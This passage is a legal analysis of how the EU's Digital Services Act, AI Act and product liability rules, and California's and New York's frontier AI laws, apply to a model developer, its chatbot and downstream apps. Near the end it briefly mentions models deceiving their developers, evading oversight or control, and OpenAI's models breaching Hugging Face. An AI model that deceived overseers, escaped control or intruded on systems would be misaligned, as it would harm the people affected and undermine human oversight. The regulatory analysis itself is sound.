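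The count passed the threshold in October 2025, when OpenAI published a figure of 120.4 million. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said then that large language models might fall under the DSA, but that this needed a "case-by-case" analysis (GDN Online). In April 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt expected a designation within days (Chandler, 2026, *European Commission Moving to Classify ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine'*), but it took another four months.

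The Commission had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission official who called it "like a search engine" because it can send users to a website when they ask. The official added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is, so on this view the category depends on the service surrounding the chatbot.

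On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE), making it the first generative AI service in the Act's top tier. The deadline for compliance is January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The published reasoning is very short. According to the statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, ChatGPT responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. The Commission had not published the decision itself when the legal scholar Tobias Mast commented three days later in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026).

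The case for calling ChatGPT with web search a search engine is strong. It can search the open web on any subject, and the definition allows results in any format. Recital 119 of the AI Act describes almost exactly this product, a chatbot that searches in principle all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and generates a single output. ChatGPT gets some of its results from outside search providers, and some websites opt out of appearing in them. Neither fact excludes it from the definition, which requires access to all websites only "in principle". Lorente and Gardhouse point out that Google indexes only a fraction of the web.

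OpenAI had also largely accepted the category. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, its transparency reports have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties for search engines since 2024. Olaizola Rosenblat adds that OpenAI did not contest the "hybrid" label. Companies have about two months from notification to ask the EU's General Court to annul such a decision. That usual period has passed, and no news outlet appears to have reported a challenge.

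A challenge to the threshold itself would probably have failed. In November 2025, the General Court dismissed Amazon's action against the designation of its online store (Court of Justice of the EU, *DSA*, 2025). But Amazon's case concerned an ordinary marketplace, and no court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI when Verfassungsblog examined the question in February 2026.

Being classed as a search engine can also have advantages. In July 2026, the Commission decided under the Digital Markets Act, a separate competition law, that Google must share search data with rivals. Chatbots with search functions can qualify for the data if they meet that act's definition of a search engine, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026). A developer that argued under the DSA that its chatbot was not a search engine would find it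 harder to claim this data. But Vermeulen and Lemoine think the DSA designation makes it more plausible that the Commission will one day name OpenAI a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, which would bring further duties.

### Whether the designation covers conversation

The Commission's announcement names ChatGPT, but the user count behind it covers only the search feature. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, noticed the mismatch and asked whether the Commission would apply the DSA to the search functions or to the whole service. MLex reported that members of the European Parliament had already asked whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

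If someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, it will probably search the web, and the DSA should apply. If the person then discusses with ChatGPT whom to vote for, the answers may come entirely from the model, and the DSA may not apply, although misinformation is at least as likely in those answers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, takes this example from Politico, which found the designation too narrow to cover most conversation.

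Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for applying Article 34 of the Digital Services Act to ChatGPT's chat function as well, because the article covers risks from a service's "related systems". If that fails, they argue, OpenAI must still examine how the model's training and design affect the information it gives to people who search. The same model writes the answers in both search and chat, so it would be hard to assess the risks of search without examining the model.

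The same article also provides a precedent for the opposing view. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging function, even though messages and public posts share an app and an account, as search and chat do in ChatGPT. If sharing an app were enough to make something a related system, Snapchat's messaging would seem to qualify too. The better argument for treating chat as a related system in ChatGPT is that it is harder to separate from search. Users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT can search automatically during a conversation, and an answer based on a search can shape later answers that don't use one.

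Even if the Commission accepts the related-system argument, it would only extend the duties of a service already in the top tier. A chatbot without web search, or one with few search users, would never come under Article 34 this way, however many people talked to it.

### Stored prompts, custom GPTs and answers from memory

Lorente and Gardhouse, writing before the designation, make a broader argument that would bring most of ChatGPT under the DSA in its own right. Their argument has three independent parts.

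Lorente and Gardhouse begin with the prompts, which users provide and ChatGPT stores. This comes close to the definition of hosting. People return to old conversations, and the chatbot needs the earlier messages to continue. Lorente and Gardhouse treat this as an implied request for storage, even though hardly anybody opens a chatbot to store text. They find support in Recital 14, which mentions a "direct request" for dissemination to the public but not for storage.

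Philipp Hacker and two co-authors had argued the opposite in 2023. They said the model produces the text that the user requests, so a generative AI service does not store information provided by its users. They also relied on a Court of Justice case about eBay, in which a host could lose its protected status by actively promoting users' offers instead of remaining neutral. A company whose model writes the content is even less neutral. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this argument for the model's answers and limit their claim to what users enter.

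This concession greatly limits the hosting argument, because most of the harms Lorente and Gardhouse discuss, such as wrong health advice or the reinforcement of a user's delusions, come from ChatGPT's answers. Stored prompts also don't make ChatGPT a platform, because private conversations are not available to the public. Users can share a conversation through a link, but ChatGPT has no searchable public directory of shared conversations, and Lorente and Gardhouse agree that link-sharing alone doesn't meet the definition. ChatGPT would therefore be an ordinary host for these prompts, and the Act's top tier of duties, which starts at 45 million users, doesn't apply to ordinary hosts.

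Custom GPTs are a better candidate for an online platform. These are versions of ChatGPT that paying users create with their own instructions and files, and that any registered user can find if the creator makes them public. The creator plainly asks OpenAI to store and publish the material, as someone does when uploading a video, so this part of ChatGPT fits the definition well. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people in the EU use custom GPTs, so outsiders cannot tell whether this part would qualify as very large by itself.

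Lorente and Gardhouse's boldest claim concerns answers that the model gives from memory, without a web search. People ask chatbots the same kinds of questions that they type into search engines, and much of the model's training text came from the web. They also cite research in which simple linear operations on a model's internal state recover many of the facts it has learned. They compare this to looking something up in an index, and warn that a strict reading of the definition would put form over substance.

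The wording of the DSA does not support Lorente and Gardhouse's argument that a model without web access is a search engine. A search engine must search, in principle, all websites, and such a model searches none. An index records which page contains which words and leads the user back to the page, but training mixes the pages together, and Lorente and Gardhouse themselves say that the resulting knowledge can no longer be traced to specific sources. Article 3(q) also counts only people who have seen "indexed" information. Recital 119 of the AI Act supports their argument about web search but weakens this one, because it describes a chatbot that performs searches and adds the results to what it already knows. Their reading would also make nearly every general chatbot a search engine, including one that could not open a web page.

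They make a more modest proposal to count every ChatGPT user, since all users have the search feature and ChatGPT itself determines when to use it. They write that ChatGPT searches for 46% of queries, but they cite a Forbes article about company culture, so the figure needs a better source. Even a reliable percentage of queries wouldn't show what share of users saw search results in a given month, which is the test in Article 3(q). OpenAI's count of search users is closer to the text, though it depends on how readily ChatGPT searches, which OpenAI controls.

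Stan warns that classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have suggested that a chatbot's output is other people's material and so falls under the legal protection for hosts. The warning is only partly right. The protection in Article 6 covers information that a user has provided, so it could apply to a custom GPT's instructions but would be a poor fit for sentences that the model composes. The VLOP label itself confers no immunity, though a company sued over its chatbot's answers would probably cite the classification.

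The same difficulty exists for search. An online search engine must be an intermediary service, and an intermediary deals with other people's information. Mast, in the Leibniz-HBI statement, considers the classification reasonable but notes that search engines were already a special case in a law about third-party content, and that chatbots fit even less easily because they also create content. A legal opinion published by die medienanstalten, Germany's media regulators, addresses whether AI search offers its own content or passes on that of others. If a court decided that a synthesised answer was entirely the company's own content, even ChatGPT's web search might fall outside the DSA. The Commission's "hybrid" label avoids this result because it covers services that both create content and pass on other people's.

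### A firm that only supplies the model

Many companies will only sell access to a model and will never run a service of ChatGPT's size. The DSA doesn't mention them. Its duties fall on whoever provides the service, and a company that returns text to another company's software is not obviously an intermediary for that software's users. It might be a host for material that its business customers store with it, but it would then have only the light duties of an ordinary host.

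A company that supplies a model for its customers' apps does not reach the DSA's user threshold through the people who use those apps. Under Recital 77, a service's users are the people who engage with that specific service, and someone who opens an app engages with the app. The DSA also has no rule for combining the users of separate services that run on the same model.

A model comes under the DSA indirectly if a customer of its developer uses it in a designated search engine. In October 2025 the Commission said that large AI models could fall under the act "if they were integrated into another service already designated", according to Agence Europe. That statement does not specify who must then comply, but Article 34 applies to the provider of the very large service. The search company must therefore assess what the model does on its results pages and reduce the risks, even if another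 firm trained the model and runs it. Similarly, ChatGPT's search feature uses results from outside search providers. The Commission designated ChatGPT, the service people use, and this did not make those providers responsible for it.

A search company that uses another company's model may not be able to assess and reduce the risks well. Article 40 of the DSA lets regulators ask it to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, but it may know little about how its supplier trained the model. The DSA gives it no right to find out, so it has to rely on its contract with the supplier and on the information that Article 53 of the AI Act requires model providers to give downstream companies. When the Commission investigates a suspected infringement, Article 67 of the DSA allows it to demand information from other businesses that are likely to have it, which could include the supplier.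 The supplier would then have to answer questions about the model, but the search company would still have the duty to assess and reduce the risks.

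## Duties attached to a product's purpose, and how the EU regimes are joined

A company that builds an app on M may stay far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users, but it is still the provider of an AI system. The AI Act has separate rules for systems, which apply to the fifty apps, to D's chatbot and to the AI features of a search engine. Whether the heaviest of these rules apply depends on what the provider intends the product for.

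### High-risk systems

Article 6 makes a system high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, that EU law requires an outside body to check for safety before sale, or if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives as examples of these uses software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit.

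The provider of an Annex III system can avoid the high-risk classification if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this judgement itself, but it must document its reasoning, show it to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exception.

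The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The system also needs a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements, before sale. Some organisations must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027.

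None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one standard, on quality management.

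The new dates give providers a reason to launch early. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the rules begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring app launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would apply to an identical app launched a month later. Recital 177 equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning one that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Replacing the model underneath an app could well qualify, and few AI products keep the same model for years, so the advantage may not last long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

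### Whether terms of use can exclude high-risk uses

A general chatbot can sort CVs whether or not its developer wants it to, so its classification depends on how an authority establishes its purpose. Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as shown by what it writes in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The 2026 amendments left this definition unchanged, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

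The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) applies this definition to general-purpose products. If D presents its chatbot as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the chatbot high-risk. D can prevent this by excluding those uses clearly and concretely, provided all of its materials are consistent with the exclusion. The exclusion fails if, for example, D's terms forbid using the chatbot for recruitment decisions but its website features a customer who uses it to shortlist applicants.

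So terms of use can keep a product out of the high-risk class, provided that D's marketing is consistent with them. Customers' actual use matters much less. If ten thousand employers ranked applicants with the chatbot despite a consistent ban, it would still not be high-risk, because the draft treats foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose by definition. The draft's general principles have no rule for a developer that can see from its own logs that customers ignore the ban.

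If D excludes these tasks, it can no longer openly sell the chatbot to recruiters, schools or lenders for them. D could sell recruiters a separate hiring product, accept the high-risk duties for that product and keep the general chatbot outside the class. If both products rank the same applicants in much the same way, this comes close to regulatory arbitrage as defined earlier. But some of this is unavoidable in a law based on purpose, since otherwise any sufficiently versatile product would be high-risk.

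For elections, the draft gives more weight to how the product behaves. Annex III includes systems intended to influence how people vote. According to EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the draft excludes general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against that use, such as a chatbot that clearly declines. A refusal is better evidence than a clause in the terms because an authority can test it. But requiring refusals for every Annex III use would also block legitimate requests, such as those from the many people who want help writing their own CVs.

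The guidelines were a draft for consultation, and even a final version would not bind the Court of Justice.

### How a downstream firm becomes the provider

A company that builds its own hiring app on M through the API is the app's provider under the ordinary definition, because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. Article 25 deals with companies that take over a system someone else has already put on the market. Such a company becomes the provider if it:

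- puts its own name on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk; or
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a staffing agency licenses D's chatbot, which D has kept out of the high-risk class, and sells it as a tool for screening job applicants. The agency has changed the chatbot's purpose, so the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and D stops being the provider of that system.

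The outcome is less clear if an employer simply pastes two hundred CVs into the chatbot and asks for a ranking. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, argues that the user defines the purpose of such a tool and may therefore take on a provider's duties. This fits poorly with Article 3(12), under which the provider defines the purpose, but the employer might still have changed that purpose by using the chatbot against D's instructions. The employer would then need a conformity assessment for a system it can't inspect. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

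The 2026 amendments specify that the original provider must give the company that takes over enough documentation to assess compliance, information on known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has made clear that others may not turn its system into a high-risk one. D's exclusion can therefore both keep the chatbot out of the high-risk class and end D's duty to help a company that repurposes it. This is partly fair, since that company ignored the terms. But the applicants it screens had no part in that, and they depend on the company to test the tool properly, which it may lack the information to do.

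The rule for model suppliers has no equivalent exception. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless the component they supply is a general-purpose model. D would have to make such an agreement with the provider of a hiring app built on M. D could still refuse to serve hiring apps, but the article does not specify who is at fault if one uses the API in breach of D's terms. The amendments added fines for breaching the cooperation duty and the written-agreement rule.

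### Transparency under Article 50

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Its duties apply whether or not a system has a high-risk purpose or a large number of users. The provider of a system that interacts with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. If the system generates text, images, audio or video, its provider must also mark the output in a way that software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market on 2 August had until 2 December to add the marks.

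Companies that use these systems have their own duty to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission adopted its final guidelines on the article on 20 July, according to Mayer Brown (2026). EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August.

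D owes the notice and the marking for the chatbot, and the app company owes them for each of the fifty apps, even though it may be unable to mark text well on its own. One common way to watermark text is to slightly change the probabilities with which the model picks its next word, and for these apps that step happens on D's servers. Recital 133 notes that marking at the model level can help downstream providers comply, but Article 50 does not require D to offer it. If an app company's supplier doesn't offer it, the company has to find another method or another supplier.

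### The ban on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material

Article 5 bans certain uses of AI. Since 2 December 2026 it has also covered systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

The ban applies to a provider that intends its system to produce such material, as the maker of a "nudification" app does. It also applies if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban just by excluding the use in its terms, because the second condition depends on what users can get from the product.

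Recital 12 of the amending regulation lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and responding to reports of abuse. They should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Isolated failures do not necessarily breach the ban, but a provider has to correct misuse that it observes or others report. Companies and authorities may try to produce child abuse material to test whether a system complies, if national law gives them a defence.

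A company that uses a system breaches the ban only if its purpose is to make the prohibited material. A private person who makes a fake nude of a classmate is normally not a "deployer" under the AI Act, because that term excludes personal, non-professional activity. Criminal law may apply to that person, and the AI Act applies to the tool's provider.

The ban covers AI systems and does not mention models sold separately. If M can generate images, D must have safeguards in its chatbot, and each company with an image app built on M must have them in its app. The app company can filter prompts and outputs, but only D can clean M's training data or retrain M to refuse. If D did neither, an app that passed requests straight to M could be illegal, while D's supply of M would not obviously be illegal. D would also be a system provider if it offered a web page for trying out M. For a large company,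 the maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Liability for a defective component

The new Product Liability Directive gives an injured person a claim for damages, which the AI Act does not. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and its definition of a component includes a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A model accessed over an API can therefore be a component, just as a downloaded model can.

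If a defect in M makes a customer's app defective and someone is hurt, the injured person can claim against D as well as the app company, without proving negligence. D has a defence if the fault lay in the app's design or in the app company's instructions, for example a system prompt that told M to give doses without warnings. A contract between D and the app company cannot remove the injured person's claim. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, and excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would need another legal basis for a claim.

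### What recitals 118 and 119 can do

A search engine that contains M can come under three sets of duties, covering the model, the search service and the AI system within it. The AI Act's main text contains little on how these duties fit together. Article 2(5) preserves the DSA's liability protections for hosts and other intermediaries but does not mention the DSA's risk assessments.

When a very large platform or search engine embeds an AI model or system, the DSA's risk-management rules apply to that model or system. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, its provider is then presumed to have met the Act's "corresponding obligations", unless "significant systemic risks" that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model.

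Taken literally, this could greatly reduce D's duties for M, and it is hard to apply. The DSA assessment covers a search engine in use, while D's model-level duties cover everything M might do, including in fifty apps the search company has never seen. The recital does not specify who must identify the additional risks, or explain why D should benefit from another company's assessment if D does not own the search engine. Help with designing a biological weapon falls partly within the DSA's category of public security, but a search company has little reason to test a supplier's model for it as thoroughly as Article 55 requires.

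Recital 118 also has limited legal force. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble is not binding and cannot justify departing from an act's provisions. A court can use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but Article 55 makes no exception for models in designated services. A company could still argue that its DSA work is evidence of compliance. The Commission enforces both sets of duties, so it could accept that work as sufficient without a court ruling on the recital.

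The 2026 amendments give another reason to read recital 118 narrowly. Under a new paragraph in Article 42, high-risk systems that meet certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The legislators therefore used an article when they wanted compliance with one law to count under another. They added no such provision for the DSA, although the same regulation revised the relationship between the DSA and the AI Act.

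Recital 119, which describes a chatbot that searches the web as a possible search engine, has a further weakness because it interprets a definition in a different law, the DSA. A 2024 preamble cannot amend that 2022 law. But the DSA's definition already allows results in any format, so the recital only has to support a reading that the words permit. Recital 118 would have to create an exception that the articles do not contain, which is much harder.

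### Who supervises which system

The Commission supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. The amended Article 75(1) makes the AI Office exclusively responsible for two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider or by another company in the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group). The second is systems that are, or are part of, a designated platform or search engine.

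| AI system built on M | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| D's own chatbot | AI Office |
| A chatbot built by D's subsidiary | AI Office |
| AI answers in a designated search engine, whoever owns it | AI Office |
| An independent company's app | National authority |
| D's own system for running a power grid | National authority |

The last row is one of several exceptions for systems built by the model's own provider. The others cover regulated products, the administration of justice, and certain systems of police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. As worded, the exceptions apply only to systems from the model's own provider, so they do not remove systems in designated services from the AI Office.

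Because the article refers to undertakings, D can't move supervision of its chatbot to a national authority by transferring the chatbot to a subsidiary. Selling it to an independent company would work, but D would have to give up the product. The duties are the same under either supervisor, although one may enforce them more strictly.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises in the EU, order access to a system and make a company's commitments binding. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to cooperate. A national authority that suspects one of these systems breaks the rules can ask the office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

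National authorities still supervise the fifty apps, while the AI Office supervises M. If M has a fault that appears in all fifty, several authorities may each see a few cases without knowing that the cases share a cause. Under Article 75(3), which the amendments left in place, an authority investigating a high-risk system can ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model that the authority couldn't get itself. The paragraph does not mention other systems, so an authority investigating an ordinary companion app or homework helper would have to rely on general cooperation.

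### The DSA assessment as the "first point of entry"

The Commission enforces both the DSA and the AI Act for AI in a designated service, but through different departments. Recital 32 of the amending regulation makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing the AI system. Officials would therefore start with the company's own account of its service and the independent auditor's findings. The DSA department may also ask the AI Office for its opinion on any risk assessment under the AI Act.

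Officials have less freedom to share evidence. Under the recital, they may use information obtained under one act to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Article 75a(8) is stricter about information the AI Office collects under its new powers. It limits use of that information to the purposes of the AI Act and does not mention consent. Suppose the DSA department found internal tests showing that a search engine's image tool readily undressed people in photographs. Without the company's agreement, the AI Office could not use those tests to enforce the new ban. It has the power to request the same documents itself, so the restriction would mainly cause delay. The restriction would be a bigger problem if the AI Office did not know that the documents existed.

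Hacker and colleagues criticised the Commission's 2025 proposal, which they said left the advance investigation of such hybrid products exclusively to the DSA team. Their concern remains because the adopted text keeps the DSA assessment first, but the DSA team's role is not exclusive. Recital 32 preserves the AI Office's power to investigate and penalise breaches afterwards. Article 75a also lets the office use its powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, and no article makes it wait for a DSA assessment. Since a recital cannot add that condition, the order of assessment is closer to a working arrangement than a legal limit.

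### Risks that neither assessment may catch

Hacker and colleagues object more broadly that putting a model in a large service can create risks that neither a separate test of the model nor a separate review of the service would find. The adopted text does not answer this objection. A biased answer from a chatbot reaches one person, but a recommendation algorithm can send a biased post to millions, and perhaps to the people it is most likely to harm. They cite the sexualised images that Grok produced on X as a near-perfect example. They want a "reciprocal" analysis, in which the assessments of the model and the service each account for the other, and someone looks for risks that arise only from the combination.

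They use hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, to show how much the two acts differ. Under the DSA, false claims about candidates or voting procedures are a risk to elections, and false claims about a person are a risk to that person's fundamental rights. But the DSA requires only designated services to assess these risks.

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of "specific":

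- **The kind of risk exists only in the most advanced models.** Older models hallucinate too, so this reading excludes hallucinations.
- **The level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models.** Hallucinations count only if newer models make them more dangerous overall.
- **The risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share it.** Hallucinations could easily count, because producing text would be enough.

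They would prefer the third reading but conclude that the second is correct, because the act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity and links systemic risk to advanced performance.

Hallucinations are a difficult case under the second reading, because newer models generally make fewer false statements. Hacker and colleagues cite rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, though both models are now long out of date. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, the average false statement from GPT-4 would have to do about 1.4 times as much harm (0.40 ÷ 0.29) as one from GPT-3.5 for the risk to stay the same, and more still for it to be significantly higher. That could happen, because a better model writes more convincingly and may attach plausible but misleading sources, so people may be more likely to act on its mistakes. Hacker and colleagues describe this as a narrow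 route at best and do not measure the extra harm.

The Code of Practice lists hallucination among the tendencies model providers should consider, but it cannot widen the legal definition of systemic risk. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have to address hallucinations in their risk management, but most chatbots are not meant to count as high-risk. If an ordinary app on M invents a criminal record for someone, the DSA's risk assessment does not apply because the app is too small, and the AI Act's risk-management duties may not apply either. The person could still turn to data protection or defamation law.

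Hacker and colleagues argue for a joint assessment on conceptual grounds and do not measure how many risks separate assessments miss. The existing rules also partly allow for one. Article 34 of the DSA covers the systems related to a service, and under the Code, model developers should consider software that others can foreseeably add. D could examine M and the results page together if it owned the search engine, but if another company owned it, neither act would require the two companies to assess them jointly.

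A joint assessment would help less with the fifty apps, because they have no DSA assessment to combine with the model's. Hacker and colleagues classify this danger as a single-model risk, in which one model's failure spreads through many products at once. A single fault in M could reach up to 100 million people, whether or not it met the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

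## American laws and bills: frontier developers, chatbots and product liability

Congress has not passed a law specifically for frontier models, so a developer's duties in the United States come mainly from state statutes, general consumer law and the courts. California and New York regulate companies that train the largest models. Other state laws regulate whoever runs a chatbot, no matter who trained its model. Injured people can also sue under ordinary product liability law. Bills in Congress would displace much of the state law on developers but leave most rules on chatbots in place.

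### Who counts as a frontier developer

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York has amended its act to bring it closer to California's, and the two now share most of their definitions.

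Both laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications (for California, see Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Model M took 2×10^26 operations to train, so both laws cover it.

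Whoever trains such a model is a "frontier developer". The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, D could not avoid the threshold by splitting into subsidiaries. But a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells very little is not "large", however capable its model. New York originally defined this class by compute and switched to revenue in the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

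Companies that only build on another firm's model, including through an API, are not frontier developers under the New York act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The act would impose no duties on the fifty companies with apps built on M.

Most firms that fine-tune a frontier model also avoid a frontier developer's duties. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Suppose a customer uses 5×10^25 FLOP to modify M. Training the resulting model took 2.5×10^26 FLOP in total, but the customer used only a fifth of that. On the most natural reading, the customer would become a frontier developer only if it used more than 10^26 FLOP itself. Under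 the European guidelines, it would become a provider at 6.7×10^25 FLOP.

### Whether an API counts as deployment

Under both SB 53 and RAISE, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Someone typing into D's chatbot uses M, and an API customer combines M with other software, so D deploys M in both cases. D also deploys M by licensing it to a search company. If D owns the search engine, the people who search are still third parties, although D might argue that a reader of an automatic summary has not received the model "for use". The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, such as access for outside testers.

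How D offers M therefore makes little difference to whether D has duties, but it can affect when D must publish a transparency report. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. If D launched M in its own chatbot and opened the API six months later, the second launch would not obviously require a report, even though API customers get M without the chatbot's system prompt and perhaps without some of its filters. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it decides that a modification is big enough for a new report, so D would have a good deal of control over whether the API launch required one.

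### What developers owe in California and New York

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months | Every three months |
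| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Large frontier developers | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", which is defined narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Bad medication advice is none of these, so if a fault in M led all fifty apps to recommend dangerous doses, neither law would treat that as a catastrophic risk, whatever the number of victims.

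The framework describes how the company sets its own risk thresholds, tests its models against them, chooses safeguards, protects the weights and uses outside evaluators. A state can penalise the company for failing to follow its framework, but neither law sets a maximum acceptable risk or lets an official stop a release. New York's original act forbade large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended text contains no such ban. Morrison Foerster report that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

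A transparency report is a short document that gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. A system card can serve as the report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but the penalty clauses mention only large developers. Private citizens cannot sue under New York's act.

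SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many near misses. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without an injury, but only if it took place outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI would have had to report the breach under SB 53 only if it involved such deception.

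Both states cover models that a company uses only internally, while the AI Act is less clear on this point. The framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight, and the quarterly summaries go to the state confidentially. A developer therefore cannot avoid these duties by withholding its strongest model from customers.

In his signing statement, Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026.

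### SB 1047 and the governor's objection

A year before he signed SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to build in the ability to shut a model down, have their compliance audited every year, and take reasonable care that the model did not cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

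The duty of care extended to "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations. If fine-tuning exceeded that level and cost more than $10 million, the result became a new covered model and the firm that tuned it became the responsible developer. Ordinary fine-tuning stays far below that level, so the original developer would have kept some responsibility for nearly every modified version of its model and for the apps that customers built on it.

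Supporters thought this sensible because the original developer knows the model best and can make it harder to misuse. Many open-source developers objected that a company can't supervise people who have downloaded its weights. The objection is weaker for a model offered through an API, because the developer still runs it.

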